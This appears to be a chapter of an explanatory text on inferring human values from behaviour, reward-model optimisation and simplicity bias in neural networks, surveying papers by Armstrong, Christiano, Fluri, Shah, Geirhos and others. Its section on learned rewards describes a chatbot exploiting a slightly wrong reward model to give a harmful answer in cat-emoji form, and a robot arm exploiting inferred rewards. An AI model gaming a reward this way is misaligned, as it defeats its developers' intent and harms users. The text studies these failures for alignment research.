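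### From behaviour to reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a machine searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine watches an expert and looks for a reward function that explains what the expert did. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000, and simplicity was part of IRL's appeal from the start. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their reason for not simply copying the expert's actions, which was that a reward function "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior". For example, "arrive soon and don't hit anything" is far shorter than a list of everything a driver does at every junction, and it still applies in a new town.

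A reward function predicts nothing until someone adds an assumption about how people act on it. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions more often:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward a person can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. With only two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with $Q$ values in place of scores. Reward models for chatbots therefore rest on the same assumption, that people's mistakes are random and that mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare.

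Many human mistakes are systematic rather than random. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The obvious explanation is that the student underestimated the work. If a learner wrongly assumes, for instance, that the student overvalues immediate pleasures, it might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. It might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

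### One person, two states, two actions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a learner could infer the mistakes and the reward together by preferring the simplest explanation. They split a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ contains what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The behaviour itself is a policy $\pi$, a complete list of what the person does in each situation. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if

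$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann let the learner know $\pi$ perfectly, so a shortage of data can't be to blame for anything that follows.

Suppose Ana works at home and keeps a packet of biscuits either in the cupboard or on her desk. In either place, she can eat a biscuit or leave the packet alone. She leaves it alone when it is in the cupboard and eats when it is on the desk. Most people would say she would rather not eat biscuits but gives in when they are within reach. The table lists this explanation and four others, along with the outcome a helper would aim for if it adopted the reward in each.

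| Explanation | Planner | Reward | Helper's aim, cupboard | Helper's aim, desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Picks the better action, but eats anything within reach | 1 for leaving, 0 for eating | Leave | Leave |
| Indifferent | Leaves at the cupboard and eats at the desk, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Either | Either |
| Greedy | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ana does, 0 otherwise | Leave | Eat |
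| Anti-greedy | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ana does, 0 otherwise | Eat | Leave |
| Intended, negated | Picks the worse action, but eats anything within reach | −1 for leaving, 0 for eating | Eat | Eat |

All five explanations predict Ana's behaviour perfectly, but a helper with the intended reward would hide the biscuits, while one with its negation would hand them to her. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate pairs, and all three can be built for any behaviour.

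This example is small enough to count the possibilities that Ana's behaviour rules out. There are four possible policies, and if a reward only ranks the two actions in each state, there are also four possible rewards. A planner assigns a policy to each reward, which makes $4^4 = 256$ planners and 1,024 planner-reward pairs. A learner who knows Ana's whole policy can eliminate three quarters of these pairs, but the remaining 256 include 64 for each reward. If all pairs were equally likely at first, the learner knows no more about what Ana wants than before.

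Regret is how far a result falls short of the best one achievable. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does in this position, some reward compatible with the behaviour gives it at least half the worst possible regret.

### What the wrong explanations cost in bits

A preference for short descriptions does not rule out the wrong pairs, even though they look contrived, because each degenerate pair adds little to a description of the behaviour itself. Armstrong recalls in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that he first hoped such a preference would remove them.

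The policy itself takes up nearly all the length of each pair's description. The indifferent pair's planner is "whatever the reward, do this", followed by the policy, and its reward is zero. The greedy pair's planner is "pick the action with the highest reward", which is a short loop in most programming languages, and its reward is "1 if the action matches this policy, otherwise 0". The anti-greedy pair changes "highest" to "lowest" and puts a minus sign in front of the reward.

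No compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy, because running the planner on the reward recovers the policy and takes only one more short instruction. If a pair were much shorter, adding that instruction would give a description of the policy shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language reasonable if it keeps this constant low. They concede that one could invent a language in which the intended pair is a single symbol, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

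Measuring running time as well as length doesn't help much, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy it contains. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help much either, because one can use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

This part of the argument is solid, but it doesn't yet show that a simplicity-seeking learner would choose wrongly. That depends on how many bits the intended planner and reward need beyond those that describe the behaviour. Suppose Ana's whole behaviour takes a million bits to describe and each wrapper adds 50. If the shortest description of her behaviour ran the intended planner on the intended reward, the intended pair would take about a million bits and each degenerate pair 50 more. Each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, so the learner would favour the intended pair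 over each degenerate pair by about $10^{15}$ to 1. If the intended pair instead needs 5,000 bits beyond the behaviour, to record which of Ana's habits are mistakes, the learner favours each degenerate pair over it by $2^{4950}$ to 1.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture their existence and give three arguments. The first is that human bias is intricate. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner has to include the size of every such effect. This shows that the intended pair is complex, but the behaviour is complex too, and may already contain the same information. They also point out that in thousands of years of trying, nobody has found a simple recipe for inferring values from behaviour, but this is only weak evidence.

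Their remaining argument, which draws on disagreement about how to interpret behaviour, is better. People from different cultures explain the same actions differently, people within one culture disagree about which choices are rational, and individuals change their minds when someone argues with them or asks the questions in another order. If informed judges can agree on everything Ana does and still disagree about which of her actions are mistakes, then her behaviour doesn't determine which ones are, and specifying any particular verdict takes extra bits. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) objected that the paper assumed this complexity without justifying it and put no upper limit on its constant. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer found the explanation convincing and raised the score.

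The negated pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. Turning any pair into its negation takes two minus signs, so the two always have nearly the same length. A difference of ten bits is still enough to settle the choice for a strict Bayesian, but nothing guarantees that it favours the right pair. Suppose a man's only aim is to avoid injuries. The rule "pick the highest reward" and the reward "minus the number of injuries" describe him correctly. The rule "pick the lowest reward" and the reward "the number of injuries" describe the same behaviour with one symbol fewer, but a helper that maximised this second reward would injure him as often as possible.

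### Why more observation does not help

When a reward model could learn to reward either length or accuracy, about 90 well-chosen labels were enough to overcome a 500-bit preference for the wrong rule. Labels can't help in the same way with inferring a person's values, because compatible pairs make the same predictions about everything the person will ever do, which leaves no case that would distinguish them.

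Science has rival theories that make the same predictions as well. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, but this does no harm, because anyone who wants predictions can use either. Two theories of a person's values can also make the same predictions, but a machine will act differently depending on which one it adopts. In the discussion below the essay, one commenter gives the example of people who avoid heroin. They might not want it, or they might want it and be making a mistake by never trying it. Both theories predict that they abstain, but a helper that adopted the second would give them the drug.

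Asking people what they want avoids this problem only if the learner already has a reason to take their answers at face value. Speech is also behaviour, and people may say things for reasons other than their being true. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) compares treating speech purely as behaviour to listening to a dishonest politician.

Looking inside a person might reveal more about what she wants, but the observer would first have to decide which parts of her brain stand for desires and which for estimates. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table with a very strong hand. She calls, either because she wants to win money and has worked out that she probably holds the better cards, or because she wants to flatter her opponent by losing to him and has judged from his confidence that he will win. Her reasoning differs between the two cases, and someone who could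 read it as a program with clearly named variables could tell them apart, but brains don't come with named variables.

### Christiano on the model of human error

Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion less formally in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asked how to find any reasonable account of roughly what that person wants. He considered this problem wide open.

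Christiano distinguishes predicting people from making better decisions than they do. For prediction, a more accurate model is always better, and a perfect one reproduces the person exactly, mistakes included. A machine meant to make better decisions has to depart from what people would do, and the error model determines where by specifying which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Predictive accuracy is no help in choosing the error model, because it doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

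He doubted that a principled search for what the brain is optimising would help, because he thought it would most likely find something like reproductive success. That hypothesis is short and has considerable scientific support as an account of why brains exist, but hardly anyone would want a machine to maximise reproductive success on their behalf.

Christiano made an exception for narrow tasks, where people act almost rationally and a crude error model is close enough. He thought inferring goals could work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

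### What extra assumptions can do

Inferring what a person wants from their behaviour also requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are claims about which rewards are plausible or what counts as a mistake, and they can't come from observation alone. In Ana's case, it is enough to assume that she chooses well when the biscuits are out of reach and that she wants the same thing in both states. Of the four strict rankings, only "leave, leave" fits both these assumptions and her behaviour. Someone who instead assumed that she chooses well when the biscuits are in front of her would infer "eat, eat" from the same behaviour.

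Practical systems often make such assumptions, usually by restricting the planner. This is good evidence that IRL can work, but the results depend on the restriction. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated agents moving around small grids, and measured how much of the possible reward an ideal planner would collect using the inferred reward. When the learner assumed a perfectly rational agent, the planner would collect 87% if the agent was rational, but only 8.5% if it chose with Boltzmann noise. When the learner assumed Boltzmann noise for the noisy agent, the figure was 91%. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Hong and colleagues that, for continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in the model of behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Most methods also assume that a person's way of acting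 stays fixed, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, although people learn as they go.

Shah and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer the planner and the rewards together. When they started it from a planner that imitated a rational agent, it recovered 86% of the reward on average. Without that step, it recovered less than 3%, yet it predicted a rational agent's moves on new grids 72% of the time, against 64% for the other version. Its planner and rewards worked well together, but the rewards were almost worthless with a different planner. The agents were simulated and the grids tiny, but the theory predicts this pattern, in which a model predicts behaviour more accurately while being far worse at identifying what the agent wants.

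Another reply is that people judge one another's mistakes easily and mostly agree. A reader of Armstrong's essay objected that everyday behavior rules out the absurd rewards, because the reader had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. This example is persuasive only because everyone already assumes that the reader didn't want to be stabbed. Armstrong answered that a few constraints like this remove the degenerate pairs he had listed but leave many others that are still simpler than the intended one. He and the reader never agreed on whether the remaining pairs would be dangerous.

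Human agreement shows that the necessary assumptions exist and that people share them, but not how many of them a machine would need. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a handful of labelled examples of biases and preferences is enough for a machine to start using psychology papers and novels as evidence about what people want. In his pessimistic scenario, the two categories are too tangled for a few examples to be enough. He argues that the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, is formally very close to a preference of taste, and much less like other biases such as hindsight bias. The machine would then sort the labelled cases correctly but misclassify others.

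Schwarzer and colleagues avoid modelling the planner by collecting behaviour on tasks where they already know the reward, and training a network to infer the reward from the behaviour. In their experiments, a simulated robot arm reached towards a target without picking anything up. The network inferred rewards from these gestures, and training on those rewards taught a second arm to move an object 82% of the way to its goal on average, compared with 90% for training on the true rewards. The method requires people to behave the same way when it is used as they did in training, and someone has to supply the known rewards, which in these experiments came from the simulator. Most of its failures occurred because the network sometimes inferred rewards that the second arm could exploit in situations the labelled data didn't cover.

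### An accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy

Gaps of this kind cause trouble even without human error. Suppose people can report the true value of any response, and a reward model learns these values with a very small average error. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., ICML 2025) examines when such a model is good enough to optimise. It uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for a reward model that has low error on its data but leads to a policy with high regret.

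The training distribution $D$ gives the share of the data for each combination of situation and action. The error $\epsilon$ is the average gap between learned and true reward over $D$, as a fraction of the range of true rewards. Regret runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. A distribution is safe, for a given $\epsilon$ and a regret limit $L$, if fully optimising a reward model with error of at most $\epsilon$ always produces a policy with regret below $L$.

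The good news is that if $D$ covers every combination at least a little, some $\epsilon$ is small enough to make it safe. It suffices that

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range of } J_R}{\text{range of } R} \cdot D_{\min} \cdot L$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest combination, $J_R$ is the total true reward that a policy earns, and $\gamma$ measures how much later rewards count. For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, nothing comes later and the two ranges are equal, so the condition reduces to $\epsilon < 0.71 \times D_{\min} \times L$. If the rarest answer makes up one in 10,000 of the training answers and the developer will accept a regret of 0.1, the average error must stay below about 0.0007% of the reward range. Fluri and colleagues show that the bound is tight to within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so a cleverer proof would not relax it much.

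For a fixed error $\epsilon$, a distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least $L$ and everything that policy does makes up less than $\epsilon$ of the data. In Fluri's example, a chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. One possible answer gives the harmful explanation with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for the emoji answer, and the emoji answer makes up one in 10,000 training answers. A reward model that gives the emoji answer 1.01 and is right about everything else has an average error of about 0.01%. The chatbot that maximises this model's score gives the emoji answer every time and has a regret of 1.

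Changing the mix of training data doesn't always help. If a developer accepts an error of 1% and there are a hundred harmful styles that don't overlap, every distribution is unsafe, because at least one style must make up 1% of the data or less.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose the starting model gives the emoji answer one time in a million, and the penalty's weight $\beta$ is 0.1. Moving almost entirely to that answer incurs a penalty of $0.1 \times \ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 1.4 points. A mistaken score of 2.9 is enough to make the trained chatbot give that answer more than 99% of the time. Because the starting model gives it so rarely, the mistake adds only about 0.0003% to the average error. Making the answer ten times rarer raises the penalty by only 0.23 points and cuts the mistake's share of the average error almost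 tenfold. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for RLHF. Their result requires only that, for every prompt, the starting model give some bad answer a low enough probability.

These are all worst-case results. They show that a bad reward model could pass the test, but not that any training method would produce one. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many real failures have this cause.

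In this example, a simplicity bias would protect the learner against the model that the proof constructs. "Reward refusals, except that the cat-emoji version of a harmful answer scores 2.9" is longer than the same rule without the exception. If the emoji answer never appears among the labels, a learner that minimises description length will leave the exception out.

It could also produce the same bad policy from a shorter rule. A reward model that had learned to penalise explanations of bomb-making would also penalise the emoji answer. One that had learned to penalise a few familiar phrases might not, and its rule could easily be shorter. The theorem allows both rules, since they differ only on answers that almost never occur in training. Which rule a network learns depends on what is simple for that network, and the theorem makes no assumption about that.

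## Experiments on what neural networks find simple

### Random networks mostly compute simple functions

A neural network passes its input through layers of small units, and adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects those in the next layer. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the error on the training examples. Large networks usually predict well on new examples, even though they have far more weights than training examples and are flexible enough to fit noise in their data, or even random labels. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this by studying what a network computes before any training.

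Mingard and colleagues studied Boolean functions that take seven binary digits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so a list of 128 answers describes a function completely, and there are $2^{128}$ such lists, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. They built a network with ten layers of 40 units, drew its weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by the length of its list of answers after compressing it with a standard method.

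If all functions were equally likely, 100 million draws would almost certainly never give the same one twice. In fact the simple ones came up again and again. The probability of a function $f$ fell roughly exponentially with its complexity $K(f)$:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. This is close to the prior of the idealised Bayesian learner, although nobody designed the network to have it.

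The exponential bias matters because the number of functions also grows exponentially with complexity. About twice as many functions have complexity $K+1$ as have complexity $K$, so a learner without a preference would nearly always learn a patternless one. If each extra bit halves the probability of a single function and doubles the number of functions, the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If each bit cut the probability by only 30%, functions 20 bits more complex would together be more than 800 times as likely as the simpler ones.

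Mingard and colleagues could test this because networks of one type lose some of their simplicity bias when the random weights come from a wider range. They trained a normal network and one with weakened bias on 64 of the 128 inputs until each got all 64 right, then tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked evenly among them would do no better than guessing. On simple targets, the network with weakened bias made far more mistakes than the normal one. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly. Even the network with weakened bias gave the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the probability of an average one, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex functions.

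This is strong evidence that the bias causes the good predictions, since the researchers varied it and kept the data the same. Widening the range of starting weights could change other things about training too, but the researchers could also roughly predict the complexity of the trained networks' solutions by combining the prior and the data with Bayes' rule. The function that the normal network found most often was typically simpler than the target.

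*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) gives a larger example of the benefit. Each input was a string of 16 binary digits, and the label depended on whether a hidden set of eight positions contained an odd or even number of ones. Two kinds of network were trained on 8,000 of the 65,536 possible strings and then labelled new strings perfectly, though memorising the 8,000 would have fitted the training data equally well. In both experiments the test inputs came from the same source as the training inputs, so the results show success only in distribution.

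### When one simple feature displaces the rest

Simplicity bias becomes a problem when several features predict the label and the simplest is not the one people had in mind. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, ran the experiments that most later work starts from. (This is a different Shah from the one who tested reward inference on small grids.) They complained that earlier writers had left "simple" vague, and proposed a definition for features. A feature's complexity is the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as that feature allows. Suppose a network has to tell white swans from bears. A boundary based on colour needs only one straight piece but gets polar bears wrong, while one based on shape needs many more pieces but is nearly always right.

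Each example in the main artificial dataset consisted of 50 numbers. The first was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separated them. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands of values, or slabs, so separating them took four cuts. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough to predict the label perfectly. A sensible classifier would use them all, because then no small change to one number could flip its answer.

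To find out which numbers a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, so that it no longer carried information about the label. This reduces performance to chance if the network depends on that feature and has no effect if the network ignores it. Shuffling the first number reduced the networks to chance, while shuffling all 49 others at once did not affect performance and left even the scores practically the same. This held for three different kinds of network, and one very wide network still used only the simple feature when there were 249 complex ones.

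When the researchers deleted the first number and trained on the same amount of data, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs alone. So neither a shortage of data nor a lack of capacity explains why the networks hadn't learned the slabs before. The presence of the simple feature stopped them. Many reports of networks taking shortcuts lack this control, and without it one can't tell whether a network could have learned the features it didn't use.

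They then built a version from images, each with a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection above a photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, even though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. This version is more realistic but less controlled, because digits and photographs differ in contrast and background as well as in the decision boundary needed to classify them.

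The most surprising result came from a dataset in which the simple feature was less accurate than the others. The first number was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so it could give the right answer at most 95% of the time. The other 49 features were seven-slab features, and each gave the right answer every time. After a wide search for good training settings, networks of six sizes scored 94% to 95% on new examples, and shuffling the first number still reduced their accuracy to 50%. They scored between 98% and nearly 100% on the training examples, which is more than the first number allows, so they must have memorised most of the examples where it was uninformative instead of using the slab features. Marty and colleagues' thresholds imply that networks would switch to the slab features with enough data, but these networks already had enough examples to learn the slab features if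 those had been the only features.

This failure happened in distribution, so the effects of simplicity bias can be detected before conditions change. Here, an ordinary test on new examples would have shown a 5% error, but not its cause.

### Confidence when the other features disagree

A careful classifier would have low confidence on an example whose first number points to one class while the other 49 all point to the other. Shah and colleagues' networks gave such an example the same score, and so the same confidence, as one on which all 50 agreed. The Bayesian learner in the earlier calculation at least kept the longer hypothesis with a small weight, whereas the other 49 features had no effect on these networks' output. Shah and colleagues point out that methods that detect unfamiliar inputs by looking for low confidence may fail for the same reason.

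Networks can also be overconfident for a reason that has little to do with ignored features. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for ReLU networks, a very common design. Each unit in a ReLU network passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its scores follow a straight-line formula. If any input is scaled up far enough, it enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, one class's lead over the others grows steadily with distance, so the network's confidence rises towards 100%.

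The theorem needs only a mild condition, which trained networks almost certainly meet. Rescaling the scores afterwards doesn't help. Hein and colleagues also show that a network whose units respond only near stored training examples becomes less confident far from them, so the problem isn't universal. In a ReLU network, the overconfidence comes from how the design extends any rule, so it affects complex rules as much as simple ones. The reward model that gave two points for every extra example in a response had this problem, regardless of why it had learned to count examples.

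This result applies only to inputs that can grow without bound, which pixel brightness can't. It also doesn't cover Transformers, the networks behind current chatbots, because attention and some of their other operations don't follow straight-line formulas. Measurements on real networks often show the reverse. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, which is roughly the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For two equally common classes, that guess is 50%, a reasonable answer for an unfamiliar input.

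So networks are not always overconfident outside their training data. But drifting towards a constant gives little protection against the failure that Shah and colleagues found, because every number in their shuffled examples was within its usual range and only the combination was new. The hospital letter in the story of the neighbour was similar, since she had seen plenty of printed envelopes.

### What later work confirmed and qualified

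Shah and colleagues proved that one-hidden-layer networks ignore the complex feature in one specific dataset. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended this to a broad family of datasets, in which the features are independent given the label and exactly one of them separates the classes linearly. If training converges, a very wide network with one hidden layer depends only on that feature, even when other features would also be enough to predict the label.

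They also looked for the effect in photographs, where nobody has marked out the features. They tested whether a network depends on only a few directions in the space of inputs by mixing two images, taking the values along those directions from the first and everything else from the second. If the network treats the mixture like the first image, it is ignoring everything else. Networks trained on two photograph collections did this, yet a second network trained only on the ignored part still classified well, so the ignored information was useful. Both the theorem and the tests are about networks with one hidden layer, and Morwani and colleagues say that deeper ones are much harder to analyse.

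The bias may not be fixed. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, again used the paired digits and photographs, and trained networks in successive rounds designed to make them learn different features. The middle layers of networks from later rounds held substantially more information about the photographs. Shah and colleagues had cautioned that failing to remove the bias with one family of training methods didn't prove that it couldn't be removed.

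A more serious qualification is that simplicity bias may not always worsen performance out of distribution. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, tested its effect in CLIP, a much larger model from OpenAI that learned to match images with captions. They strengthened or weakened the bias by adjusting certain operations inside the network, and measured the change by comparing the model's sensitivity to gradual variation across an image with its sensitivity to fine detail. A stronger bias went with better accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, but worse resistance to images that an attacker had subtly altered to fool that particular model. Shah and colleagues had conjectured that simplicity bias explains both poor performance out of distribution and vulnerability to such attacks, but in CLIP the two moved in opposite directions.

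The studies needn't contradict each other. Shah and colleagues made the simplest feature the one that would stop working. In real photographs, fine detail often depends on the camera or the place, and it can be less reliable than broad shape. When it is, a preference for smooth, simple features would discard the unreliable detail.

### Shortcuts and how easily a network can extract them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave one name to many such failures that researchers had previously described separately. One network recognised cows well on grass but failed when they stood on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token that appeared on the scans, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia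 rate to make its predictions.

Geirhos and colleagues sort rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fail on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on the training data and on new examples from the same source, and fails only when conditions change, whereas the intended rule keeps working. They add that which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging.

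Geirhos and colleagues give the toy example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In training, every star was at the top right or bottom left of the image and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when they changed. The position rule was simpler for this network because it received the image as a plain list of pixels. The rule needs only one weighted sum, with positive weights for pixels in two quarters of the image and negative weights for pixels in the other two. Recognising a shape wherever it appears is far more complicated for such a network, although "stars are pointed" would seem the simpler rule to most people. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns everywhere in an image, couldn't have taken this shortcut.

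Researchers therefore have to measure what a network finds easy, and several studies have done so. In 2020 Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks usually favoured the feature that was easier to read off from the untrained network with a single weighted sum of its activations. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) continued this work by separating a feature's *predictivity*, which is how often it gives the right label, from its *availability*, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

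In the artificial data, the core feature gave the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut somewhat less often. The researchers made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger number. Relying on the shortcut a little can be rational when the features are correlated, so they compared each network with the best possible statistical classifier. When the features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was scaled up enough, they favoured it even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks did this more, while linear ones, which only add up weighted inputs, hardly did it at all.

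Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for a simplified ReLU network. Let $a$ be a feature's scale and $\mu$ the distance from each class's average to the dividing line, so that $\mu$ is larger for more predictive features. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$. By this formula, the network can be more sensitive to a feature that is right 60% of the time than to one that is right 90% of the time if the first is a little over five times as large. The derivation involves several approximations, so the exact figure is only a rough guide, but the trade-off between scale and predictivity agrees with the experiments.

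The loud and quiet features in these experiments each needed only a single straight cut, so they were equally simple by Shah and colleagues' definition, and naming one takes no more bits than naming the other. The networks still favoured the loud one. A standard image network likewise favoured the larger shape in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. Attributing a shortcut to simplicity therefore requires showing that the two features were equally loud.

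The two properties are also hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how strongly shortcuts correlated with the true label and found that their measured availability rose with the correlation.

### The same data, different learners

There is no agreed definition of simplicity for neural networks. Paren lists several: few straight pieces, slow variation across the input, few parameters, dependence on few directions, and a short computer program. Paren expects these definitions to agree on most functions that weren't specially constructed. But Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, found that the data alone can't reliably be used to predict what will be easy for a network. They ranked pairs of image classes by how well each of several models could tell them apart. The rankings agreed only partly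 between models, and the distance between two classes' average images explained about 6% of the variation in one network's accuracy.

Bell and Sagun also found that the bias can cause harm without a shortcut. They trained a network on an easy group and a hard group of equal size, with the same mix of labels in each. The gap in accuracy between the groups was larger than when they trained a separate network on each, because the shared network prioritized learning the easy group. They saw the same pattern when they trained networks to estimate age from photographs, with racial categories as the groups.

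Changing one part of the learner while keeping the data fixed gives more direct evidence. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. They used a program to search for a better function than ReLU, the usual choice. The program repeatedly trained a fresh network with a candidate formula, checked it on data outside the training set and adjusted the formula.

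The search barely improved image classification. Starting from ReLU, it found a formula very similar to a widely used variant. For other tasks, it found much more irregular formulas that did better. One of these tasks used the same images but asked for the class as a number on a scale. Others used tables of data, such as electricity records. Ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees on such data, but the networks with new formulas closed that gap by computing more complex functions. Teney and colleagues conclude that the usual degree of simplicity bias is nearly ideal for image classification, probably because researchers developed their designs on images, but too strong for some other problems.

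The researchers then tried pictures that combined digits and photographs, with ten classes. An ordinary ReLU network used only the digits, and when only the photograph was informative it scored no better than the 10% expected from chance. With one of the new formulas, the same network relied far more on the photographs, and with another it favoured the digits. This is good evidence that the design of the network, as well as the data, helps determine which feature it uses. But accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone, and with long enough training the network drifted back to the digits. To find the formula that favoured photographs, the researchers also needed validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so they already had examples that distinguished the two features.

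The type of network also matters. Paren compared Transformers with plain multilayer networks on data with five short rules, each right 60% of the time, and one long rule that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both types generally failed to learn the long rule once it involved ten or more digits. With unlimited fresh examples, the plain networks improved, but the Transformers often did worse than they had with 8,000. Their stronger simplicity bias helped them ignore noisy labels but made them bad at finding complicated rules. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings. Still, the results show that adding data moves a learner to the longer rule only if training can find that rule.

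The last component is the optimiser, the procedure that uses errors to adjust the weights. The classic optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most quickly reduces the error on a handful of examples. Muon, a newer and faster optimiser used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4, changes each step so that the weights move equally far in every independent direction, including those in which SGD would barely move them. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows how this affects simplicity bias in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. SGD learns one feature at a time in these networks, starting with the strongest, while a simplified Muon learns all of them at the same speed.

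The researchers compared SGD and Muon on handwritten digits with a planted shortcut. Each training image contained one extra lit pixel whose position identified the digit, and the researchers measured accuracy on images without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon because it learned the digits first and the pixel late, while Muon learned both from the start. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better. The pixel was now the stronger feature, so SGD learned it first, while Muon learned the digits at the same time as the pixel.

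| Extra pixel | What SGD learns first | Better on images without the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Faint | The digit | SGD |
| Bright | The pixel | Muon |

This result is evidence against equating simplicity bias with a preference for short rules. A list of ten pixel positions is far shorter than any description of what handwritten digits look like, however bright the pixel is, yet SGD learned the digits first when the pixel was faint. Here SGD favoured whatever stood out most in the data, much as in Hermann and colleagues' experiments with loudness.

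Losing the bias can also hurt generalisation, as Dragutinović and colleagues found in another test. A network had to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, all of which expressed the same simple rule. It saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training. With SGD, it learned the shared rule and handled the other 35 correctly. With the simplified Muon, it fitted the 14 equally well but apparently memorised them one by one, and it failed on the rest. The shared rule was the simple hypothesis here, so the preference for simplicity led to correct answers on the unseen combinations.

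### Planted shortcuts and human judgements

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew in advance which feature was the shortcut. They could therefore shuffle, dim or delete it to show that the network preferred it, that it led to errors elsewhere and, in the best cases, that removing it would have let the network learn the alternative. For the cases they built, this evidence is about as strong as any we have about neural networks.

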